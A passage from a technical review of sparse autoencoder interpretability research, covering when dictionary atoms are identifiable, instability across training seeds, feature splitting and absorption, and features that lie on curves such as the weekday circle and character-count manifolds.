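Suppose atoms d₁ and d₂ appear only together, with strengths a and b. If the strengths are always in the same proportion, the data contain only one direction, and nothing in them suggests two atoms. If the strengths vary independently, the data reveal the plane that contains both atoms, but not the atoms themselves, because

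a d₁ + b d₂ = ½(a + b)(d₁ + d₂) + ½(a − b)(d₁ − d₂).

Both sides use two atoms, so sparsity can't be used to choose between the pairs, and more data of the same kind would not help. This is why Garfinkle and Hillar require that the sets containing a given atom have no other atom in common.

An SAE's weights cannot be negative, which excludes the second pair whenever a is less than b. This constraint does not exclude the pair d₁ − 0.1d₂ and d₂ − 0.1d₁, which builds the same signals with positive weights. A penalty on the sum of the weights would favour the original pair over this one, but that preference comes from the training objective, not from the number of active atoms.

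The same problem arises when only one of the features depends on the other. For example, a layer might have an atom for "animal" that often appears alone and an atom for "dog" that appears only with "animal". The "animal" atom is identifiable from the data, but replacing "dog" with the sum of the two atoms changes the weight of "animal" without adding any active atoms. If the two atoms have equal strength whenever a dog is present, the new dictionary needs only one atom for a dog instead of two, so it is sparser than the dictionary that generated the data.

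### Checking the premises

To apply the theorems to a layer's activations, an analyst has to accept several premises, only some of which are open to measurement.

| Premise | What an analyst can check |
|---|---|
| Each activation is a sum of a few atoms | Whether the learned dictionary rebuilds new activations with few atoms |
| The remaining noise is small | The size of the reconstruction error |
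| The atoms occur in varied combinations | Whether each latent is sometimes active without each of the others |
| The atoms are distinct enough | The coherence, but not the spark or the restricted isometry constants |
| The numbers of atoms and active atoms are right | Only indirectly, by comparing several settings |

All of these checks use the learned atoms and codes, while the theorems concern the true ones. Garfinkle and Hillar show that if a proposed dictionary and its codes satisfy all the conditions of their theorem, every other solution must agree with them to within the noise. An analyst can therefore, in principle, certify a learned dictionary without knowing the true one. But no one knows an efficient way to do this in general, since even deciding whether a dictionary satisfies the spark condition is NP-hard.

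Low reconstruction error alone is weak evidence for sparsity, because a large enough dictionary can give every training example its own atom. Testing on new activations exposes this extreme case, but it doesn't rule out a dictionary that approximates a smooth, dense structure with many closely spaced atoms.

The check for varied combinations is the easiest to carry out. A table records, for every ordered pair of latents, whether the first was ever active without the second. If it never was, the data may not be enough to separate their atoms. Passing this check is not sufficient, because the theorem also requires many examples of the same combination. With thousands of latents, most exact combinations may occur only once.

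The number of active atoms is the hardest premise to test. Suppose every signal in the data is a multiple of a single atom, but the analyst allows two atoms per signal. We can then replace d₁ with d₁ − d₂ and write d₁ as the new atom plus d₂. The new dictionary still fits every signal perfectly with at most two atoms, but one of its atoms is wrong. If the analyst allows too few, the true codes are ruled out.

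Garfinkle and Hillar minimize the average number of active atoms, which avoids having to choose the limit exactly. This gives the same guarantee when there is more data. In the example, it would restore d₁, because the original dictionary needs only one atom per signal. The SAE of Bricken and colleagues penalizes the sum of the weights instead, so this theorem does not apply to it directly.

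## What sparse autoencoders recover

An SAE is a statistical estimator that uses a layer's activation vectors to estimate a dictionary of atoms and a sparse code for each vector. If the layer builds its activations from a fixed set of atoms, a good estimator should find those atoms, and find them again when retrained. Nobody knows the true atoms of a language model, so researchers can directly test only whether retraining gives the same atoms. To judge whether an SAE finds the true ones, they rely on synthetic data and theory.

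### One pass or several

Classical dictionary learning algorithms alternate between finding a sparse code for each signal, with the dictionary held fixed, and improving the dictionary given the codes. They compute each code from scratch, in many small steps. An SAE instead learns an encoder that computes the code in a single pass. This is called amortized encoding, and it makes training on billions of activations practical.

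The previous section showed that one pass can activate the wrong latents when atoms overlap. It can also miss the right ones. Take the atoms d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and d₃ = (0, 0, 1), and the signal d₁ + 0.5d₃. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. If its encoder takes the inner product of the signal with each atom, it gets 1, 0.8 and 0.5. With k = 2, it keeps d₁ and d₂ and misses d₃, even though d₂ is not part of the signal and scores 0.8 only because it overlaps with d₁.

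Matching pursuit avoids this mistake. It works like orthogonal matching pursuit but never refits earlier weights. Here it picks d₁ with weight 1 and subtracts it, which leaves 0.5d₃. The inner product of d₂ with this remainder is 0, so the second step picks d₃ and the reconstruction is exact. (A trained encoder could also solve this example, because three independent atoms in three dimensions have a linear inverse. An overcomplete dictionary has none.)

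Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, built the procedure into MP-SAE, an SAE whose encoder runs a fixed number of these steps. On handwritten digits, with 1,000 atoms and 10 steps, it learned a more coherent dictionary than four one-pass SAEs, but the atoms it chose for any one image were less coherent than theirs. Early steps tended to pick atoms that looked like whole digits, and later steps added pen strokes.

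A companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), tests the method on synthetic data with 20 known concepts. Eleven were parents, and three of the parents had three children each. Parents were orthogonal to children, while concepts on the same level overlapped by a controlled amount. When the overlap was low, SAEs with ReLU or BatchTopK (which applies the limit k on average over a batch) tilted the children's atoms towards their parents. The Matryoshka SAE, whose training objective is designed for hierarchies, kept the levels apart but introduced spurious negative correlations between siblings. Only MP-SAE recovered the structure both between and within levels, but it also failed when the overlap was high.

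This test suits matching pursuit, since removing each chosen atom's contribution favours concepts that are orthogonal across levels. On four vision models, MP-SAE also explained more of the variance with the same number of active atoms. The true concepts in those models are not known, so this result shows only that MP-SAE gives a more efficient description. The method is also greedy, so it never revises a bad first choice.

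### Different seeds, different latents

Training an SAE starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the seed.

To compare two SAEs, Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one with a different latent in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They made one pairing from the encoder vectors and another from the atoms. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of latents were shared. An atom that just meets the threshold has only 49% of its energy along its partner, so the low share isn't due to a very strict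 threshold. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% of latents were shared.

When nine SAEs were trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one SAE still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well (0.865 on a scale from 0 to 1), but its alignment with the latent it was matched with in another SAE was only 0.10. So one training run can miss interpretable latents that another finds, and a clear description does not show that a latent will reappear.

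In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2 and recorded how often each latent of one SAE had a close match in the others. The average was about 75%, much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but the model was different, the dictionary was half the size, and a match required only similar atoms. Most latents reappeared either almost always or almost never, so the average does not describe a typical latent.

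The table compares SAE types on the same layer. "Stable" latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs and "unstable" ones in at most 5%. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold.

| SAE type | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total weight | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
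| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Paulo and Belrose likewise found that SAEs with a weight penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and that larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced agreement. Longer training helps only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

The unstable latents matter less to the reconstruction. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones, and removing four times as many of them still did less damage. But they seem to be more than noise, since together they span much the same subspace in every run. In a synthetic test with 100 atoms in 32 dimensions, 20 of the atoms lay in a single plane. Latents for those 20 reappeared about a quarter of the time, while latents for the other 80 reappeared almost perfectly. The SAEs had recovered the plane but represented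 it with different atoms, as we would expect when the data do not determine the atoms within it. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that all instability in real models has this cause.

Low reconstruction error does not guarantee that an SAE has recovered the features a model uses. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, the reconstructions were already close to the reference's after 5 million tokens, but only 2% of latents met a strict matching test. After 50 million tokens, 29% did. Even a second SAE trained on all 500 million tokens might fall well short of a 100% match with the reference.

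None of this contradicts Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem, because the theorem assumes exact reconstruction and even the most accurate SAEs in the table leave about 10% of the variance unexplained. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds along with the reconstruction error.

### The same dictionary can give different codes

Even if two training runs find the same atoms, they may disagree about which atoms a given activation contains. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved this in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* with a construction like the following. A dictionary contains the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5. The vector (1, 1) is the sum of the first two and also 0.745 times the sum of the last two. Two encoders can therefore share this dictionary and both reconstruct the vector exactly, yet have no active latents in common. The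 theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but not whether trained ones have this ambiguity.

The restricted isometry property would rule them out, but checking it with 4,096 atoms and 40 active would mean examining more than 10⁹⁶ combinations. Nelson and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition, the approximate restricted isometry property. They pool the atoms active in the codes of two inputs that actually occur, and require only that weighted sums of these atoms have nearly the same energy as their weights.

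They proved that if two SAEs meet this condition and have low error on essentially all inputs, their dictionaries and codes nearly agree, up to order and sign. The remaining disagreement shrinks to zero as the error does. The proof also needs varied data, in which no two atoms always occur together and the weights within each combination vary freely. When the researchers formalized the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, they found that their original version of that last assumption was too weak and replaced it. The result covers only inputs like the training data, and it doesn't show that the atoms the SAEs agree on are the ones the network uses.

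The identifiable SAE, or iSAE, changes a TopK SAE by allowing negative weights, so one atom can represent two opposite directions, and by adding a penalty that pushes the dictionary towards the approximate property. A second version, iSAE-ME, also has an encoder that refines the code in five steps. The table shows how much the codes of two runs overlap, measured as the number of latents active in both divided by the number active in either. Every SAE had 4,096 atoms, with 40 active at a time. DINOv2 is a vision model.

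| SAE | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 | Error on Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 | 0.166 |
| Negative weights only | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 | 0.177 |
| iSAE | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 | 0.179 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 | 0.148 |

On synthetic data with randomly chosen atoms, the full set of changes works almost perfectly, but the results on real activations are mixed. For Pythia-160M, an overlap of 0.398 means two runs agree on roughly 23 of 40 active latents. Negative weights alone raise this to about 31, the penalty lowers it to 28, and the five-step encoder lowers it to 22 but has the lowest error.

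The penalty improved the dictionaries. When Nelson and colleagues discarded the encoders and computed codes for Pythia-160M with orthogonal matching pursuit, the overlap rose from 0.398 with negative weights alone to 0.472 with the penalty added. The SAE's own encoder didn't benefit. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the codes remain unstable mainly because the optimization is difficult. Whatever the cause, the five-step encoder shows that solving the inner problem better can lower the error and still leave the codes less reproducible.

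### Structure that comes from the objective

Even if every run agreed, the agreement might reflect the training objective more than the network. Two common observations raise this suspicion. The first is feature splitting, where several narrow latents in a larger SAE replace a broad latent from a smaller one. For example, Bricken and colleagues saw a latent for base64 text, which encodes data as characters, split into separate latents for digits, letters and encoded ASCII text. The second is absorption, where a broad latent fails to activate on some inputs that fit its pattern. A latent for words that start with S might not activate on "short" because another latent represents that word.

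Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that the objective alone can produce both. He places no restriction on the encoder and studies the objective of Bricken and colleagues, which penalizes the sum of the weights. He derives conditions that any optimum must satisfy, whatever the data.

The important case is a child feature that is active only when its parent is. Let "dog" have the atom p and "labrador" the orthogonal atom c. A labrador produces the activation ap + bc, where a and b are positive, and other dogs produce only a multiple of p. Two latents that match these features pay a penalty proportional to a + b for each labrador. Now tilt the labrador atom towards "dog" by a small amount t, so that it becomes c′ = (c + tp)/√(1 + t²). The same activation is then

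ap + bc = (a − tb)p + b√(1 + t²) c′.

The reconstruction is unchanged, but the weights now add up to a + b(√(1 + t²) − t), which is less than a + b for every positive t. If a = b = 1, the total falls from 2 to 1.41 as t goes from 0 to 1. At t = 1 the weight on p is zero, so the "dog" latent does not activate on labradors, an effect called absorption. If every breed gets its own latent in this way, no general "dog" latent remains, and this is called splitting.

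The tilt works because a labrador is always a dog. If "labrador" sometimes appeared without "dog", a would be zero in those cases and the new weight on p would have to be negative, which the SAE does not allow.

Dorrell's general condition covers all pairs of latents. Let θ be the angle between the atoms of latents i and j, and let mⱼ be the average weight of latent j, which is sometimes zero. Then −cos θ must lie between the smallest and the largest value of

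zⱼ/mⱼ − 1

over the inputs for which latent i is off. If latent j is rare and varies freely while i is off, this range is wide and almost any angle is allowed. But suppose i is "dog" and j is "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, zⱼ is zero, so the range shrinks to the single value −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which makes the two atoms identical. A parent and child with different atoms therefore cannot both survive in an optimal dictionary.

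With more than two latents, the condition constrains all the angles jointly. Dorrell tested the pairwise form on an SAE trained on GPT-2 and found no violations among 14 million pairs on the kind of text the SAE was trained on. The condition does not hold automatically, since violations appeared when he ran the same SAE on French or German Wikipedia or on computer code. They often occurred because one latent was active only when another was.

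The same penalty also favours ever finer latents. If two different atoms with weights a and b rebuild an activation, their total weight, a + b, is greater than the activation's norm. A single atom pointing at the activation would need a weight equal only to the norm. So with unlimited latents, an optimal solution gives each data point its own atom, except that points in the same direction from the SAE's offset can share one, and points very close to the offset need none. This would happen even if the activations were random noise, so continued splitting is not evidence that the network contains ever finer features. A missing "dog" latent also doesn't show that the network has no representation of dogs in general.

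Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they do not account for the limits of a one-pass encoder. They also apply to SAEs that penalize total weight, which TopK SAEs do not do. The SAEs with that penalty were the most stable in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison. If Dorrell is right, these SAEs are partly reproducing the distortion of hierarchies that their objective causes.

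### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that every representation is exactly a nonnegative weighted sum of at most K atoms from a fixed dictionary of M. They also require that sums of up to 2K atoms never come close to cancelling, which is one half of the restricted isometry property.

Hillar and Sommer's theorem compares dictionaries with the same number of atoms and the same limit on how many are active. Peng and colleagues allow both numbers to vary. Their original dictionary has M atoms, with at most K active at a time. They proved that if the data cover every combination of K atoms richly enough, no well-behaved dictionary can describe the data exactly with fewer than K active atoms. A dictionary with fewer than M atoms needs at least 2K active atoms for some inputs, and one with exactly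 M atoms and the limit K must be the original. Their theorem does not cover larger dictionaries that use K or more atoms at a time.

Real SAEs are probably too small to hold every atom, and they never reconstruct perfectly. Peng and colleagues proved a result for such SAEs that they call the recovery principle. It applies to an SAE that has m < M latents, uses the correct K, and has an error within a constant factor of the best possible. Such an SAE recovers every atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common. A larger SAE should therefore keep the common atoms of a smaller one and add rarer ones.

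The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², the number of atoms the guarantee covers grows only as √m, where m is the size of the SAE, so making the SAE 32 times as large multiplies that number by less than 6. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the guarantee covers.

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on embeddings of 90 million texts.

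The first prediction is that latents persist as SAEs grow. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the atoms for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger SAEs. Larger SAEs also kept about as many broad latents as smaller ones while adding narrow ones. With k-means, a standard clustering method, the groups instead got smaller as their number grew.

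SAEs trained on different data also share some latents. One comparison used five training sets, including one with only Wikipedia-based data and another with none. Across pairs of these sets, 26% to 59% of latents matched. In a baseline using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the orthogonal directions of greatest variance, at most 15% of directions matched, and the median was 1%. Similar statistics in the training sets are therefore unlikely to explain all of the agreement.

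The third is that large enough SAEs recover parents and children together. The researchers used labelled hierarchies of word beginnings, places and biological species. At every level, the best single latent matched the labels most closely in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Some parents disappeared in medium-sized SAEs and came back in larger ones. The table shows how often the latent for words beginning with "a" was active on words with three more specific beginnings.

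| Latents in the SAE | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", which are latents that combine several atoms. Suppose the atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat". An SAE with one latent for them learns a blend of all three. With two latents it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent responds to pets in general. With three it can learn each atom separately. The decomposition of the "a" latents fits this account, but this reading assumes that the latents of the largest SAE are the true atoms, which is still in question.

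Most latents can persist across SAE sizes even when SAEs trained with different seeds share few of them, because common latents should recur more reliably than rare ones. Peng and colleagues found that more common latents were more likely to persist. A small SAE contains mostly common latents, whereas the large SAEs that Paulo and Belrose compared presumably contain many rare ones.

The experiments used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, usually for search or comparison. That vector is the model's output, so no later layer uses it, and the experiments cannot show that a model computes with these atoms. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory on the residual stream next.

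### Very wide dictionaries and the wrong sparsity

For a very wide dictionary, Dorrell's theory leads to one atom per data point or direction, while Peng and colleagues expect an SAE to approach a fixed list of atoms. The two results rest on different assumptions, so they don't conflict mathematically.

The main difference is how the SAE limits active latents. A penalty on total weight always favors merging "dog" and "labrador", however small the penalty is, because merging them reduces the weight without changing the reconstruction. A TopK SAE allows a fixed number of active latents, so merging gains nothing if that number is large enough for both atoms. The reported latents fit this explanation. Dorrell found no forbidden parent–child pairs in his SAE with a weight penalty, while Peng and colleagues extracted 114,762 parent–child pairs from their largest Gemini SAE, including a chain from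 food to potatoes to hash browns.

Peng and colleagues also exclude some dictionaries. A dictionary with atoms for "dog", "labrador" and their normalized sum breaks their rule against cancellation, because the first two can cancel the third. A dictionary with one atom per data point would break the rule many times. But ordinary SAE training doesn't enforce this rule, so a real SAE with more latents than there are atoms might use the extra ones for combinations of atoms. The recovery principle doesn't cover that case, because it assumes fewer latents than atoms. The experiments don't test it either, since they use at most 131,072 latents for 90 million texts.

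Even under the atomic theory, the data do not determine the atom of a child feature that appears only with its parent. For hierarchies, the theory therefore implies that an SAE will find when each feature is active, but not necessarily its exact direction.

All of this depends on allowing the right number of active latents. If a labrador needs two atoms and the SAE may use only one, it can at best merge them. When Peng and colleagues let their smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest, the dip in the "a" latent disappeared, so much of the splitting may have come from too tight a limit. They suspect that the weight penalty in Anthropic's large SAEs is also too strong. By Dorrell's argument, weakening it would not be enough, since any positive penalty favours the merged atoms.

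If the limit on active latents is too high, wrong atoms can fit the data as well as the right ones. This may be why raising the limit, k, from 32 to 80 more than doubled the share of unstable latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs. Reconstruction error fell over the same range, so choosing k by reconstruction error alone would have meant picking the least reproducible dictionary.

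## Features that occupy a subspace or a curve

The theories behind SAEs treat a feature as one direction with a varying strength. Days of the week don't fit this well because they form a cycle, with Sunday as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. Seven points in order from Monday to Sunday along a line can't have this property, but seven points around a circle can, and a circle needs two coordinates.

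Two coordinates may describe two separate features rather than one two-dimensional feature. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, while separate coordinates for different dog breeds might be parts that are never active together. A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducible. Points spread evenly around a circle are irreducible because, however the coordinates are rotated, knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

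Real activations rarely meet this definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature is to being reducible. One score is the lowest statistical dependence between the parts over all rotations. Another is the largest share of points that lie close to a single line. By the strict definition, seven exact points on a circle would be reducible, because a line through two of them contains two sevenths of the data.

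The researchers searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping SAE atoms that pointed in similar directions and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the reconstructions from three groups placed the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century in order around a circle. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on the combined scores. The researchers could interpret few of the other groups and do not know why.

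### Do models use the circles?

Engels and colleagues tested models on questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Llama 3 8B got 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, even though it has circular representations of both weekdays and months.

An experiment on the two larger models moved the activation for the day or month in the question to another point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector. When the activation was moved to points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended on the angle.

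These interventions show that later layers read the day or month from this plane, but not that the models add by moving around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the intermediate result into an unrelated addition prompt, the model output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never output a month. The circle therefore represents the input and output months, while the addition uses a representation of numbers.

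### Covering a circle with single atoms

Suppose an SAE can use only one latent at a time to represent points on a circle of radius 1. If the nearest atom is at an angle φ from a point, the best weight is cos φ and the error has length sin φ. An error of at most 5% requires

φ ≤ arcsin(0.05) ≈ 2.87°.

If each atom covers 5.73° of the circle, covering all 360° takes 63 atoms. Two orthonormal vectors spanning the plane represent every point exactly, with coordinates cos θ and sin θ. The gap grows with the number of dimensions. Covering a sphere to the same accuracy takes at least 1,599 atoms, while three coordinates represent it exactly.

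An SAE that can use two latents at a time can reconstruct every point on the circle from three atoms spaced 120° apart. But a penalty on total weight favours adding atoms between them, as in feature splitting, because an atom added halfway between two others lowers the total for that point from 2 to 1. In a TopK SAE, narrow latents help for a different reason, which is that each point then uses fewer of the k latents allowed to be active.

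Each of the 63 latents detects a small range of angles, and a person could describe each one accurately. But someone reading only those descriptions would not learn that the latents represent values of a single variable, or that the last range is next to the first.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a curve or surface. In capture, a few atoms span the subspace containing the curve or surface and are active together. In shattering, each atom covers its own region of the curve or surface. In dilution, many redundant atoms overlap. They trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and found mostly dilution. For calendar years, some atoms responded to the last digit and so were active every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

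The SAE's reconstruction still contains the curves, so an analyst can recover them by identifying which latents belong together. For colours, days and temperatures, Bhalla and colleagues could identify the groups from how latents activated together, but not from the similarity between atoms. This may be one reason Engels and colleagues found so few interpretable groups, although the comparison of the two methods used only three latents for each concept.

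Bhalla and colleagues also suggest that curves explain why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different atoms, because many sets of atoms cover a curve equally well. This is plausible when there are few atoms. If we rotate three evenly spaced atoms by 60°, each new atom has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the nearest old one. But if we rotate 63 atoms by half the distance between neighbours, the similarity is 0.999, and they would count as the same atoms under the usual tests.

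### Counting characters along a curve

Some texts have lines of a fixed maximum width, so a language model has to predict where each line ends. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model must track the number of characters in the current line, even though its input is a sequence of tokens of different lengths.

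The average activations for each character count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions contained 95% of their variance. The count therefore doesn't lie along a single direction, even though a weighted sum of the activations predicts it well (R² = 0.985). Removing these six dimensions greatly increased the model's error only when the next token was a line break. Replacing the activation's position in this subspace with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break.

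A curve suits this task better than a line or a separate orthogonal direction for each count. To keep 150 counts far enough apart on a line, the model would need some very large activations. Separate orthogonal directions would use 150 dimensions. A curve in six dimensions keeps nearby counts distinguishable without either problem.

The extra dimensions also help the model compare the count with the line width, which it represents on another curve. An attention head rotates one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The inner product is then largest when the line is nearly full. If both quantities had only one coordinate, their product would grow with both instead of peaking where they match.

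In a dictionary of 10 million latents, Gurnee and colleagues found ten that cover the count curve. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65. Two or three were active at a time, and together they reconstructed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' dictionary vectors. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports similar hill-shaped responses in openly available models. Automatically generated descriptions of these latents often missed their role in counting.

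### What SAEs assume about time

An SAE encodes each token's activation separately. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show what this implies by treating the training objective as a probability model. Minimizing reconstruction error plus a penalty R is equivalent to finding the most probable codes under a prior, which describes the codes we expect before seeing the activations. The penalty is a sum over tokens, so the prior for the codes z₁, …, z_T is a product:

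P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) · … · exp(−λR(z_T)).

This prior treats the codes at different tokens as independent and expects the same degree of sparsity throughout a text.

Lubana and colleagues found that the activations of two language models did not fit these assumptions. The number of dimensions they occupied grew as the text went on, and the correlations between tokens depended on their position. The activations for the previous 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation, whereas 500 random directions in a layer with 4,096 dimensions would explain only about 12%.

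An SAE with a mismatched prior can still produce codes that are correlated over time, because the data also affect the codes. A limit on the number of active latents has more definite consequences. Lubana and colleagues proved that if this limit is no greater than the local dimension of a smooth surface, an SAE with low error must use different codes for some neighbouring points. The circle, for example, has a local dimension of one, so an SAE with one active latent must switch between atoms as the point moves. As a text continues and its activations occupy more dimensions, a limit that was high enough at the beginning may become too low.

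The proposed alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation into two orthogonal parts. A learned attention mechanism predicts one part from earlier activations. The other part contains what is new at the current token, and it is the only part that the method encodes sparsely and assumes to be independent over time.

The predictable part separated stories into events and correctly parsed garden path sentences, which readers tend to misinterpret at first. Standard SAEs did much worse on these tests. The predictable part also followed smooth paths through conversations, but this is weaker evidence because anything calculated from a long context tends to change slowly.

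### Steerable filters and group sparsity

Image processing has long had a way to avoid using a separate detector for every angle. Let Gₓ and G_y be filters that measure how quickly a blurred image changes horizontally and vertically. The filter that measures the change at any angle θ is

G_θ = cos θ · Gₓ + sin θ · G_y.

Two filters therefore provide the response at every angle. William Freeman and Edward Adelson called such filters steerable in 1991. Filters with more complicated shapes need more components, generally two for each angular frequency.

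Group sparsity extends this idea to dictionaries by dividing the atoms into groups and limiting how many groups are active. Within an active group, the weights can vary freely. In the group lasso, which Ming Yuan and Yi Lin introduced in 2006, the penalty is the sum of the groups' norms:

λ Σ_g |z_g|, where |z_g| = √(z_g₁² + z_g₂² + …).

For a point on the unit circle with weights cos θ and sin θ, an ordinary penalty on total weight is 1 on the axes and rises to 1.41 midway between them, so it favours points on the axes. The group penalty is 1 at every angle, so it selects a subspace without favouring any basis within it.

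In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built three kinds of SAE that use groups of atoms, which they call blocks. The vanilla version keeps the k blocks with the largest norms. The Grassmannian version does the same but requires the atoms within each block to be orthonormal, and uses the same atoms for encoding and decoding. The third applies the group lasso penalty and shrinks each block's weights towards zero without changing their proportions.

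On synthetic sums of circles, spheres and other shapes, a single block reconstructed 93% to 97% of the variance of a shape's contribution, compared with 53% for an atom of an ordinary TopK SAE. The test itself causes part of this gap, because one direction can account for at most half the variance of an evenly covered circle. Changing two earlier methods to follow the same principle also improved them. SMixAE's score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 when it used signed weights and selected whole blocks. MFA's score rose from 0.38 to 0.88 when it could add several components together instead of being limited to one component per activation.

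For the vision model DINOv3, Fel and colleagues compared how many bits each method needs to describe an activation. Grouping atoms into blocks reduces the bits needed to record which atoms are active. With three atoms per block, for example, it takes about 81 bits to specify 8 active blocks out of 4,096, but about 247 bits to specify any 24 atoms out of 12,288. When all the bits were counted, the Grassmannian version gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four dimensions. Even blocks with 16 dimensions used only about three of them on average. But the bit count treats all combinations of atoms as equally likely, so a coding scheme that accounted for which atoms occur together could reduce the ordinary SAE's disadvantage.

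The image network InceptionV1 is well known for its many neurons that detect curves at different orientations. Ordinary SAEs find even more of these detectors, but a single block stayed active for all orientations. Its first three angular frequencies accounted for 89% of its variance, so six dimensions captured most of its structure. In DINOv3, another block tracked the amount of sunlight on twelve 3D models as a simulated sun moved.

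These successes are all in vision. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would need changes to work as well on language or video, partly because the structure of those data over time requires different assumptions.

### Are enough narrow latents as good as a curve?

A large enough SAE can represent any curve of finite length as accurately as we need. This may be enough if the goal is only to reconstruct activations. Explaining a calculation is harder, because the explanation also has to describe how the latents interact.

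Suppose a network adds two angles. If an explanation represents each angle in a plane, the trigonometric identities for modular addition describe the whole calculation. With 63 latents for each angle instead, the explanation has to give the result for each of 3,969 pairs of inputs. Halving the permitted error takes 126 latents for each angle, which makes 15,876 pairs. The results follow a simple pattern, but describing it requires recognizing that the latents represent angles.

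Gurnee and colleagues call this extra length a "complexity tax". They also found latents useful for discovering the mechanism, since they had made little progress when they began with only probes and interventions. The ten latents led them to the curve, which gave a simpler explanation of how the attention heads compare the count with the line width. Working out such a curve takes a lot of effort, though, and may be impractical for concepts that are hard to measure.

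A curve can also suggest values that the model does not use. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shifted an activation towards the previous day, which suggested that the weekday circle might represent time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but found that phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while moves of the same size outside the weekday plane changed it by one to two hours.

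They also moved activations around the circle in an early layer and measured the effect on the model's output. The output changed little near each of the seven days and quickly between them. Expressing uncertainty between two days moved activations towards the centre of the circle instead of along the arc between the days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle is better understood as seven separate states. One latent per day might then describe the days of the week better than a continuous angle, although the circle still shows which days are neighbours.

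This doesn't settle the question for quantities with many close values. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, probes for the character count had a typical error of about 5 characters, which is more consistent with a continuous curve than with 150 separate states.

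## Structure in the activations and structure the model uses

The weekday circle contains points between Monday and Tuesday, but moving an activation to one of them barely changed the model's output. An SAE can mislead in the same way, because its atoms describe structure in a layer's activations, and later layers may compute with different structure.
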